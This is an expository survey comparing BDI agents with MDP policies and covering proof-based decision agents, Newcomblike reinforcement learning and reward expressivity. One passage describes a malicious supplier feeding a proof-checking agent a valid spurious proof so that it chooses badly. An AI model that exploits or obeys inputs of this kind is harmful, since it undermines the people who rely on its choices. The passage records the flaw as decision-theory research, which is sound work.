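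The match between i-plans and the optimal policy depends almost entirely on the assumption about expected utility. For the courier, the optimal policy at γ = 0.95 is to take the lift, which is worth about 0.952. But the i-plan "take the lift to the office" covers a single ride, which succeeds half the time, so on its own it is worth 0.5, while the i-plan "take the stairs" is worth 0.9. A courier that rated each i-plan by its own path would therefore take the stairs and depart from the optimal policy. To rate the lift correctly, it has to add the value of being back in the hall after a failed ride, and that value is part of the solution to the MDP.

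Simari and Parsons use this to explain why BDI agents fall short of the optimum. The agent chooses a goal before looking for a way to reach it, so it commits without knowing what reaching the goal will take or how likely it is to succeed. Suppose a desk in the hall also accepts parcels, for a reward of 0.95, and the courier can always reach it in one step. The office's reward is 1, so a courier that picks the goal with the highest reward chooses the office. But if γ = 0.9, the best way to the office is worth only 0.909, and the desk would have been better. The courier could avoid the mistake by working out what every goal would take to reach before choosing one, but BDI designers wanted to spare the agent that calculation.

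Simari and Parsons also give a procedure for extracting an i-plan from any policy, optimal or not. It follows the policy from the present state, assumes that each action has its most likely result, and stops when the value of the states no longer rises. The last state becomes the intention. This can go wrong when success takes several tries. If the lift worked only 40% of the time, taking it would still be optimal at γ = 0.95, with a value of 0.93. But each ride would most likely leave the courier in the hall, so the procedure would never reach the office.

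### From plans to policies

In the other direction, Simari and Parsons start from an i-plan and give the i-th action on its path a value of i times the plan's utility. All other actions get 0. For a plan of utility 1 that leads from state 18 through state 15 to state 25, the three states get the values 1, 2 and 3. Value iteration then spreads these values to the states off the path. If the agent stops the calculation early, the result is still usable, because an agent that strays from the path will return to it by the shortest route, though perhaps not the best one.

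Simari and Parsons call the numbers a reward function, but the numbers work only as fixed values of the marked states. If the agent could collect them repeatedly as rewards, it might do better by walking back and forth along the path than by finishing it.

Their fourth proposition is that the same method, applied to a set of i-plans, gives a policy that agrees with all of them. This can hold only if the plans never conflict. Suppose the courier is in the hall and has one plan for reaching the office, which starts with the lift, and another for reaching the cellar, which starts with the stairs. A memoryless policy has only one action for the hall, so it can't agree with both plans. The BDI agent can have both because its current intention determines which one it follows. An intention is a form of memory, and a modeller who wants a memoryless policy can include the intention in the state.

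One can also build a complete policy by working out which intention and plan the agent would adopt in each state. Simari and Parsons concede that this would take at least as much work as solving the MDP directly, and that the mapping is at first "of theoretical interest only".

### The Tileworld experiments

In their 2004 paper *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons had already tested how much a BDI agent loses in practice. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a standard test for agents in a changing environment. The agent moves on a square grid, one cell at a time in any of eight directions, and scores by reaching holes, which appear and disappear at random. It always knows where all the holes are. Its success is measured by the share of all holes it reaches before they vanish.

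An exact MDP for this task has n² · 2^(n²) states on an n × n grid, because the agent can be in any of n² cells and each cell may or may not contain a hole. That is 4,608 states for n = 3, about a million for n = 4 and 838,860,800 for n = 5. Simari and Parsons reported that they could solve the MDP only up to n = 4 or 5. For larger grids they gave the MDP agent a simplified view. In one version it considered only the closest one, two or three holes. In another it saw a 7 × 7 window centred on itself, which they assembled from four overlapping 4 × 4 grids that they had solved exactly.

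The BDI agent, taken from earlier work by Martijn Schut, adapted how often it reconsidered its intentions. It planned a route to one hole at a time and, in most settings, had to stand still for a few steps whenever it made a new plan. Simari and Parsons varied how fast the holes changed and ran each model 20 times at each speed.

On the 7 × 7 grid, the MDP agent that considered the three closest holes did best, beating the BDI agent even when the BDI agent could plan without pausing. On the 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did far better than both MDP agents when the holes changed slowly, although it now had to pause for two steps to plan. Its lead shrank as the holes changed faster, because many vanished before any agent could reach them, but it never fell behind.

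The order reversed because of what each agent could take into account. A policy for the three closest holes needs about 960,000 states on the 7 × 7 grid, roughly as many as the exact 4 × 4 problem. On the 20 × 20 grid it would need over four billion, so Simari and Parsons had to reuse their models from the small grid. With the 7 × 7 window, the MDP agent saw at most 49 of the 400 cells. The BDI agent saw all of them, and its route-planning time grew only in proportion to the size of the grid. On the small grid the BDI agent lost this advantage, and the policy's ability to prefer a hole with others nearby mattered more, because the BDI agent planned for only one hole.

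Simari and Parsons call their work preliminary and their approximations crude, and they leave open whether better approximations would change the result on large grids.

### Whether the result still holds

The 2004 comparison depended on storing a policy as a table with an entry for every state. An MDP agent no longer has to do this. It can search forward from its current state. Three moves ahead on the Tileworld grid, there are only 8³ = 512 sequences of actions, although chance can give each sequence several outcomes. The agent can also use a neural network that computes an action from the whole grid. The network doesn't have to grow with the number of possible arrangements of holes.

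Deep reinforcement learning has produced agents of this kind for a similar task. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a network that learned by trial and error to solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers found predictions of the agent's future moves in the network's internal activity. In some cases the network formed a simple plan, evaluated it, and changed it if it was infeasible or could be improved. The researchers could steer the agent's actions by intervening in this process. An earlier study found that networks of the same design rivalled others built specially for planning.

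So the experiments no longer give a reason to expect BDI agents to beat MDP agents in large worlds. They still show that an agent using a rough method that considers the whole world can beat one using an exact method that considers only part of it. A network trained on the 20 × 20 grid would probably do at least as well as the BDI agent of 2004, but this is an inference from Sokoban, where boxes do not vanish while the agent is thinking. The network would also need a lot of training before it made a useful move, whereas the BDI agent needs none if someone has written its plans.

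The Sokoban agent also blurs the contrast between plans and policies. Its network is a policy in the MDP sense, but it selects actions by forming a plan and revising it.

### Combining the two

Several designs give a BDI agent the probabilities and rewards of a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. In the architecture of Rens and Moodley (2018), in *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching*, each goal has a level of desire that rises while the agent neglects it:

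$$D(g) \leftarrow D(g) + W(g)\,\bigl(1 - \sigma_g(B)\bigr)$$

Here W(g) is the importance of goal g, and σ_g(B) is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the agent's present beliefs B satisfy it. The goal with the highest level becomes an intention if it is compatible with the agent's current intentions. The agent then looks a few moves ahead and chooses the actions that best serve all its intentions together, minus the cost of acting. If it has several intentions and makes too little progress on one, it drops that one for a while.

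Rens and Moodley tested the design on a 6 × 6 grid where the agent could collect twelve items and visit four corners. With all the weight on collecting, it picked up an average of 11 items in 100 actions. With equal weight on all five goals, it visited each corner more than twice but picked up only 0.6 items. In a second test, the agent managed a pack of batteries. It kept the voltage in range 66% of the time when it could pursue both its goals at once, and 54% when it had to alternate between them. These tests show that a designer can steer the agent by changing its weights. Rens and Moodley didn't run a plain BDI or POMDP agent for comparison, so the tests don't show that the hybrid performs better than either.

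The hybrid still chooses its goal before working out what reaching it would take, since the level of desire for a goal depends on how much it has been neglected, not on how hard it is to reach. An earlier hybrid by Rens and colleagues, which used the logic-based agent language Golog, looked ahead to find the most valuable goal before choosing, but Rens and Moodley judge this much less efficient.

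Other designs keep more of the classical BDI agent. Rens and Moodley describe AgentSpeak+, in which a programmer writes the plans but can leave gaps for a POMDP planner to fill when the agent reaches them. They also describe a method by Pereira and colleagues that solves the POMDP in advance and turns the policy into BDI plans. The agent can then act quickly, but someone has to repeat the process whenever the model changes.

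Translating in the opposite direction helps people check an agent for errors. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) introduces a simplified BDI language and proves that its programs can be represented as Markov chains or MDPs. Before anyone uses the agent, a tool can then compute the probability that it will do something wrong. The agent can also run such calculations while it operates to predict the result of each option.

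More recent work often borrows only part of the BDI model. *Proactive AI* (2026) uses the idea that intentions should persist but remain open to revision. Its conversational assistant schedules future messages and reconsiders them when something new happens. Agiollo and Omicini worry that many designers of language-model agents ignore beliefs, desires and intentions altogether. They argue that this may get a simple agent working sooner but makes complex systems harder to engineer.

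### Reading intentions from behaviour

In a BDI agent, anyone who wants to know what the agent intended can look it up in the program. A policy contains no such entry, which matters if, say, a self-driving car hits someone and a court asks whether it meant to. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a way to infer intentions from a policy in an MDP. They compute the highest and lowest probabilities with which any reasonable policy would bring about the event, and measure where the agent's own policy lies between them:

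$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{agent}} - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

A value of ρ near 1 counts as evidence of intention only if the scope of agency, the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities, is large enough.

The courier example shows why the second condition is necessary. Taking the stairs breaks the courier with probability 0.1, and taking the lift never does. A courier that takes the stairs to save time has ρ = 1 for breaking itself, the highest possible score. Only the small scope of agency, 0.1, prevents the conclusion that it wanted to break. If the stairs were much more dangerous, the scope of agency would no longer be small, and the measure would not distinguish a courier that accepts a risk from one that seeks it, as in the dentist problem. Cano Córdoba and colleagues partly address this by also testing the agent in similar situations where the circumstances differ.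 For example, a courier that wanted to break would still take the stairs if the lift became fast and reliable.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) instead uses the BDI model to explain how people choose where to go. In its simulation, an agent first draws a kind of place it wants to visit, then a particular destination among those it believes are open, and this destination counts as its intention. Two agents with the same desires can go to different places if one wrongly believes the nearer place is closed. An MDP can represent this difference if its states include the agent's beliefs, but not if they record only which places are open.

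## Agents that act on what they can prove

Every model so far separates the agent from its surroundings. The courier chooses an action, and a table or a list gives the building's response. Around 2010, contributors to the web forum LessWrong tried to describe decisions without this separation. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) treats the whole world as one computer program, U, which takes no input and returns a utility. The agent is a smaller program, A, which U calls at one or more points. Nothing is random, and A has access to its own source code and U's.

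In one of Slepnev's examples, U returns 5 if A() = 1 and 10 otherwise. The agent can return 1 or 2, and it should return 2. To find this out, it searches for proofs of statements of the form

$$A() = a \;\rightarrow\; U() = u$$

and returns the action with the best proven result. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to reason about programs. Here the agent needs to prove that A() = 1 implies U() = 5 and that A() = 2 implies U() = 10. Both follow from the code of U alone.

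This may be the sparsest description of a decision that still determines what to do. It consists of two programs, a proof system, a list of actions and a ranking of outcomes. It has no states, probabilities or discount factor, and the modeller doesn't have to specify where in U the agent is.

But A() has only one value, so all but one of these statements have a false premise. In logic, an implication with a false premise is true whatever follows the arrow. If the agent returns 2, then "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000" and "A() = 1 → U() = 5" are both true.

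### How a valid proof can lead to the worse action

Suppose the agent stops searching once it has found one value of u for each action. For action 1 it finds the correct value, 5. For action 2 it finds a proof that A() = 2 implies U() = 0. Since 5 is more than 0, it returns 1. But then A() = 2 is false, so the implication is true and the proof contains no mistake. Such a proof is called spurious, and this case is called the five-and-ten problem.

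Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier can give this agent a valid proof that makes it choose badly. The paper credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger of such proofs.

The story is consistent, but showing that a spurious proof exists also requires Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. If □P means "PA proves P", the theorem states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

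By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only if it proves P, even though □P → P is true for every P because whatever PA proves is true. If P is a contradiction, □P → P is equivalent to "PA is consistent", and the theorem becomes Gödel's result that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". It also uses the basic rules of provability logic, which treats "is provable" as an operator, written □. Under these rules, if PA proves X, it also proves that X is provable, and if it proves both X and "X implies Y", it also proves Y.

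1. Suppose PA proves L. Then PA proves □L → P, which is equivalent to L, and it also proves □L. So it proves P. This gives □L → □P.
2. By assumption PA proves □P → P, so it proves □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L, and therefore also □L.
4. From steps 2 and 3, PA proves P.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems agents face when they are part of their environment, applies Löb's theorem to the five-and-ten problem. Let P be the statement "A() = 1 → U() = 5, and A() = 2 → U() = 0". Suppose the agent returns 1 if it finds a proof of P, and otherwise returns 2. If P is provable, a long enough search finds the proof, and the agent returns 1. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. PA can prove each of these steps, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so the agent does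 return 1.

This agent looks for one particular proof, which seems like cheating. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows that the argument also works for an agent that searches more generally, if PA can prove enough about the order of the search. If there is a proof that action 2 gives 0, the agent has to find it before any proof that action 2 gives something else. Without this condition, one could argue in the same way that the agent returns 2, which would make PA inconsistent.

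An agent that tries short proofs first gets the simple example right, because the correct proofs are very short. But *Embedded Agency* points out that spurious proofs can be short too. If someone replaces U with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the correct proofs get longer while the spurious ones stay about the same length.

### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Vladimir Nesov suggested a remedy, which Slepnev (2011) worked out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should consider what follows from its algorithm having one output or another. The agent has three steps:

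1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a value u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

The first step is called playing chicken with the universe. Suppose PA proved that action 2 gives 0. From the code of U, it also proves that action 2 gives 10. U can't return both, so PA would prove A() ≠ 2. The first step would then make the agent return 2, so PA would have proved something false. If everything PA proves is true, this can't happen, so the agent finds only the correct values and returns 2. PA can't prove that the agent returns 2, because this argument assumes that PA is sound.

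Slepnev's 2010 agent has no such step, but taking the highest value it finds in any proof gives it a similar safeguard. If PA proved A() ≠ 2, it would also prove that action 2 gives a million, and the agent would return 2. Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014) restates this kind of agent in provability logic. Spurious proofs can still exist there, but they never lead to a worse outcome.

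Benson-Tilsen identifies exactly when an agent without the first step goes wrong. The agent tests possible values for each action in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. In the five-and-ten case, suppose it tests 5 first for action 1. It then returns 1 if it tests 0 first for action 2, but returns 2 if it tests 7 first, because a proof of A() ≠ 2 would make it record 7 and choose action 2. So an optimistic first guess has the same effect as playing chicken. Benson-Tilsen proves that testing the highest possible outcome first for every action is the only order that guarantees the best result, whatever the actions' actual outcomes are.

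Benson-Tilsen still finds the solution unsatisfying because the agent works only by undermining its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

### Predictors and copies

The philosophers' standard test for such agents is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box. It puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent then takes either the opaque box or both.

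In Slepnev's version, U calls A twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to pay out. The agent can prove from U's code that taking one box gives $1,000,000 and taking both gives $1,000, so it takes one. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, recommends taking both, because the predictor has already filled the boxes.

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use the prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that reasons causally assigns the same probability p to its copy cooperating, whatever it does itself. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects, and so does its copy. A proof-based agent proves that cooperating gives 2 and defecting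 gives 1, so it cooperates. Nobody has to tell it which parts of U are copies of itself. If the opponent's program looks different but is provably equivalent, the proof search will find the equivalence.

One can write Newcomb's problem as a standard MDP with one state, in which taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, note that this also works for a predictor that guesses the action with a fixed accuracy. But the modeller has already assumed that the contents of the box depend on the action, which is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about. The proof-based agent works out the payoff of each action for itself. When its search ends, it has a small deterministic MDP in which choosing the best action is trivial.

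*Embedded Agency* describes the standard approach as dualistic, in which the agent stands outside the environment and affects it only through fixed inputs and outputs. A real agent is part of its environment, made of the same materials, and much smaller than it. Slepnev's model removes the boundary between agent and environment but, like the dualistic approach, unrealistically gives the agent a complete description of the world.

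### Cooperation by proof

Two different programs can also use proofs to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a single round of the dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier authors had proposed a program, called CliqueBot in the paper, that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two CliqueBots whose code differs in a trivial detail defect against each other. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever ends.

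FairBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. Because PA proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it might seem that they could equally well both defect. Let F be the statement that the first cooperates and G the statement that the second does. The definition of FairBot gives □G → F and □F → G. If PA proves "F and G", it proves each statement, so both are true. PA can itself prove this implication, □(F and G) → (F and G). By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "F and G", and both programs cooperate. No corresponding argument exists for defection, because a FairBot searches only for proofs of cooperation.

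This works even if the two FairBots use different programming languages, and in many cases different proof systems. It also works with a limit on the length of proofs, as long as the limit is high enough.

FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, although defecting would give it a better outcome. PrudentBot corrects this. It cooperates if two conditions both hold: PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does so only when PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and because an inconsistent system proves everything, showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent.

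With the payoffs above, each program in the left column earns:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | An exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, whose choices depend only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards simpler modal agents. Provability logic determines how any two modal agents play against each other, and Barasz and colleagues wrote a program that calculates the outcome. They also prove that PrudentBot's second test has no simpler substitute. If a modal agent considers only how the opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot, because both provably cooperate with it and it cannot tell them apart.

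No program, including PrudentBot, does best against every possible opponent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot does badly against it. Barasz and colleagues think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they have no precise definition of "best" that excludes these opponents. They also warn against concluding that rational agents in general will cooperate in a single round, since few agents can reliably read each other's source code.

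### Reinforcement learners and predictors

Bell and colleagues study how the usual algorithms for learning in an MDP behave in a world that contains a predictor. They define a Newcomblike decision process as an MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards may also depend on the agent's policy. In their practical example, a self-driving car that drives carefully on a single day prevents accidents with little downside. But once other drivers know that a type of car always drives carefully, they cut in front of it, and its journeys take much longer.

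Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner explores enough and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the learner takes is the best available, given that it follows that policy.

Their version of Newcomb's problem uses smaller payoffs. If an agent takes one box with probability p, taking one box pays 10p on average and taking both pays 10p + 5. Taking both always pays 5 more, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take both, which earns 5. Averaged over both actions, a policy earns 5 + 5p, so always taking one box would earn 10. The learner doesn't find this better policy because, when it experiments with taking both boxes, the prediction still reflects its usual policy.

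Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he predicts the agent will be. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability one half. A learner that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and rarely experiments can't converge to this policy. Learners that choose more randomly at first and slowly become decisive can do better. In a variant where the best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability two thirds, they reliably found that policy if they became decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions where these learners almost surely never converge.

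They suggest learning the value of whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies a similar idea to small problems with one state. Its agent plans for the worst case over a set of probability distributions, much as under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues let the environment simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done in other circumstances. They argue that an agent can do well across many such environments only if it takes its own behaviour into account.

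### What proof search costs

No algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether Peano arithmetic proves it. Slepnev's 2011 agent therefore needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best action, not to build a practical agent.

Slepnev also designed an agent that needs no oracle. It searches until it has a proof for each action, then continues for about 10^L steps, where L is the length of those proofs. In simple cases this is long enough to find a contradiction with any spurious proof. But proofs of only 100 symbols would require 10^100 steps, and the method can fail if the spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than the correct ones.

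Chance is another problem. If the stairs might break the courier, the agent can't prove a single value of u for taking them. A comment on Slepnev's 2014 post suggests using expected utilities as the outcomes, so that the agent proves that the stairs are worth 0.9. This works if U contains all the odds, but it brings probabilities into the description. It also doesn't cover an agent that is unsure which U it is in, or one that hasn't had time to find a proof.

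Replacing proofs with probabilities brings the spurious statements back. A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post describes a world where action 1 gives a utility of 1,000 and action 2 gives 5. Suppose the agent assigns 99% probability to "action 1 implies utility 1" and to "action 2 implies utility 5". It chooses action 2. Both statements are then true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1, so checking their accuracy would never reveal the mistake. An agent that instead calculates expected utility given each action divides by zero if it is certain that it won't take one of them. Logical induction and reflective oracles are later attempts to give such agents usable probabilities.

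An agent can misjudge an action even if it has a small chance of taking it. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would then be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left. Deliberately trying each action now and then helps if the agent faces similar choices often enough. A reinforcement learner would discover in this way that action 2 yields 10. The proof-based agent can't, because it starts with the complete code of U and has no means of correcting it.

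Proof-based agents also have no equivalent of the Bellman equation, which lets an MDP agent solve a long problem one step at a time. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) have the agent choose a whole policy at once. With two possible observations before each of ten choices, and two actions each time, there are 2,046 possible observation histories and 2^2,046 policies. The agent would need a proof about each policy unless it could prove early that one of them gives the best possible outcome.

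Being good at prediction can be a disadvantage. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a human and a proof-based agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers sum to at most 10, each player receives the amount they wrote. Otherwise, both receive nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, because it would receive nothing if it wrote a higher number.

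### What would have happened otherwise

All these agents choose by considering what would happen if their program returned something it doesn't in fact return. Philosophers call this a logical counterfactual. Playing chicken avoids the problem by making sure PA can't rule out any action.

The proof-based method works only for the agent's own choice. Soares and Fallenstein apply it to a program that always returns "low", where "high" would give 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. PA proves that the program doesn't return "medium", so it also proves that if the program returns "medium", it gets 3. If the method checks "medium" before "high", it selects "medium" as the program's best option. It is not clear that such a program has options. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

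A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post proposed a test for silly implications. Under this test, "P implies Q" is silly if a proof that P is false, or that Q is true, is shorter than any proof of the implication. Slepnev replied that changing the proof system to make some proofs longer could change the result.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a harder case, in which U gives 5 for action 2. For action 1, U gives 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so gives 10.

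Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then it has found that proof, and PA can also prove that the agent takes action 1, by retracing the search. PA therefore proves that U equals 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so PA is inconsistent and U equals 0. PA can prove this argument, so it proves that action 1 gives 0.

This proof would pass the reader's test, because PA proves neither that the agent avoids action 1 nor that U yields 0. Yet PA is consistent, and the agent's choice can't change that, so action 1 ought to yield 10. The agent finds no proof that it does, so it takes action 2 and gets 5.

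## Temporal formulas and rewards as statements of a goal

The courier's owner can state the goal as a reward for entering the office or as the formula F *office*, "eventually office". At γ = 0.8, the stairs are better under the reward and the lift is better under the formula, so they are different goals. Another reward might still match the formula.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of stating goals by treating a goal as a ranking, with ties allowed, of all memoryless policies in an environment. An environment consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and the probability of each starting state. One way of stating goals covers another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. A Markov reward depends only on the latest transition and ranks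 policies by expected return, and the modeller may choose any rewards and any discount factor γ below 1. An LTL formula ranks policies by their probability of satisfying it. The modeller may write a new reward or formula for each environment.

A weaker test requires only that the reward make the right policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call this test rather trivial, because any memoryless policy that picks one definite action in each state passes it. The modeller can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, but this requires already knowing the policy. In large environments, algorithms also rarely find the best policy, so a useful reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

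### A badly chosen reward and an impossible one

In the hall, a memoryless policy is specified by the probability p of taking the stairs. On each step, the courier enters the office with probability 0.5 + 0.4p and leaves the hall permanently with probability 0.5 + 0.5p. The satisfaction probability of F *office* is therefore (0.5 + 0.4p)/(0.5 + 0.5p). This falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.9 at p = 1, so policies that use the stairs less often rank higher under the formula.

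Two rewards give these expected returns:

| Reward | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 1 for entering the office | (0.5 + 0.4p) / (1 − 0.5γ(1 − p)) |
| −1 for breaking | −0.1p / (1 − 0.5γ(1 − p)) |

If the owner gives a reward for the office, the return falls as p rises when γ is above 8/9, which gives the formula's ranking. When γ is below 8/9, the return rises with p, which reverses the ranking. If the owner penalises breakage instead, the return falls as p rises for every γ. So at γ = 0.8 a Markov reward with the formula's ranking did exist, but the owner had chosen the wrong reward.

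The penalty works only because the courier in this building must eventually either arrive or break. If it could also wait in the hall, waiting forever would incur no penalty and would tie for the best score, even though it never satisfies F *office*.

No other Markov reward gives the formula's ranking in this new environment. Under F *office*, a policy that takes the lift with probability q on each step and otherwise waits scores 1 if q is above 0, and 0 if q = 0. A discounted return can't jump at q = 0, because rewards far in the future count for little, so a tiny change in q changes the return only slightly. If all policies with q above 0 have the same return, the policy with q = 0 must have it too. Subramani and colleagues prove the same result for a similar environment with two states.

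This failure matters little in practice because few owners would want to ignore delay altogether, as the formula does. If the owner only needs to rank "always lift", "always stairs" and "always wait", a reward of 1 for the office and −5 for breaking ranks them in the same order as the formula at every γ.

### A goal that no Markov reward can state

Another failure concerns a more natural goal and doesn't depend on randomised policies. Suppose a lift alternates between two floors, whatever the courier inside does, and is equally likely to start on either. On each floor, the courier shows a green or a red light. The owner wants the courier always to show the same colour, but doesn't mind which. In LTL this is G *green* ∨ G *red*.

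There are four policies that pick one definite colour for each floor. The two matching policies satisfy the formula with probability 1, and the two mixed ones with probability 0. Let J(x, y) be the expected return for showing colour x on the upper floor and y on the lower. Since the light doesn't affect the lift, the courier spends the same time on each floor under every policy. The return is therefore a sum of two parts, U(x) + L(y), where U(x) comes from the upper floor and L(y) from the lower. It follows that

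$$J(\text{green}, \text{green}) + J(\text{red}, \text{red}) = J(\text{green}, \text{red}) + J(\text{red}, \text{green})$$

because both sides equal U(green) + U(red) + L(green) + L(red). If both matching policies had a higher return than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger. So no Markov reward produces the ranking, whatever the discount factor.

The argument adapts an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), in which the agent should use each of two actions in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues also mention a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction. They consider three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs of a fixed length. For each, they find tasks that no Markov reward captures.

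The result can depend on how strictly "acceptable" is defined. Suppose every light policy is acceptable except red on both floors. If the three acceptable policies must have equal returns, the equation above forces the fourth to have the same return. If they only need higher returns than the fourth, a reward of 1 for each green light is enough.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For each fixed policy, it calculates the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming can solve all the inequalities together. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it needs the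 transition probabilities. If the modeller may use only a finite set of reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm exists.

Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, using small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The two matching light policies are an extreme case, since they differ on both floors. But people don't choose their goals by drawing policies at random, so the experiment doesn't show how often real goals have no suitable reward.

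### A ranking that no formula can state

Rewards can also produce rankings that LTL can't. Suppose that the courier acts in a deterministic environment and can serve one of three customers each morning, who pay 2, 1 and 0. The owner wants to rank "always serve the first", "always serve the second" and "always serve the third" in that order. If the payments are used as rewards, the returns are 2/(1 − γ), 1/(1 − γ) and 0, which matches the owner's ranking.

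In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, a deterministic policy produces exactly one run. An LTL formula is either true or false of that run, so the policy satisfies it with probability 1 or 0. If this probability is the policy's score, one formula can't give three such policies three different scores. Subramani and colleagues use the same argument with rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

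Chance makes more scores possible, such as the 0.9 for the stairs, but the environment determines these scores. The owner can't use a single formula to say how much more one customer matters than another. Giving several formulas different weights would solve this, but the weights would in effect be numerical rewards.

### Seventeen ways of stating a goal

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating goals and settle, for every pair, whether one covers the other. These are six of the 17, each with a goal that it can't state:

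| Way of stating a goal | What it ranks policies by | A goal it can't state |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | expected discounted return | always show the same light |
| Average reward | reward per step in the long run | take the better of two paths that end in the same place |
| LTL formula | satisfaction probability | a strict ranking of the three customers |
| Reward machine, in which reward can depend on history | expected discounted return | "eventually office" when the courier may wait |
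| Function of a Markov return | any function of the expected return | use each of three actions at some time |
| Score for each run | expected score | reach the office with probability at least one half, with no preference beyond that |

Markov rewards, average rewards, LTL and reward machines all give each run a score and average the scores over runs. No such score can express the goal in the last row. If a policy that always arrives and one that arrives half the time have the same average score, then arriving and not arriving must have the same score, and the owner would have no reason to prefer arriving.

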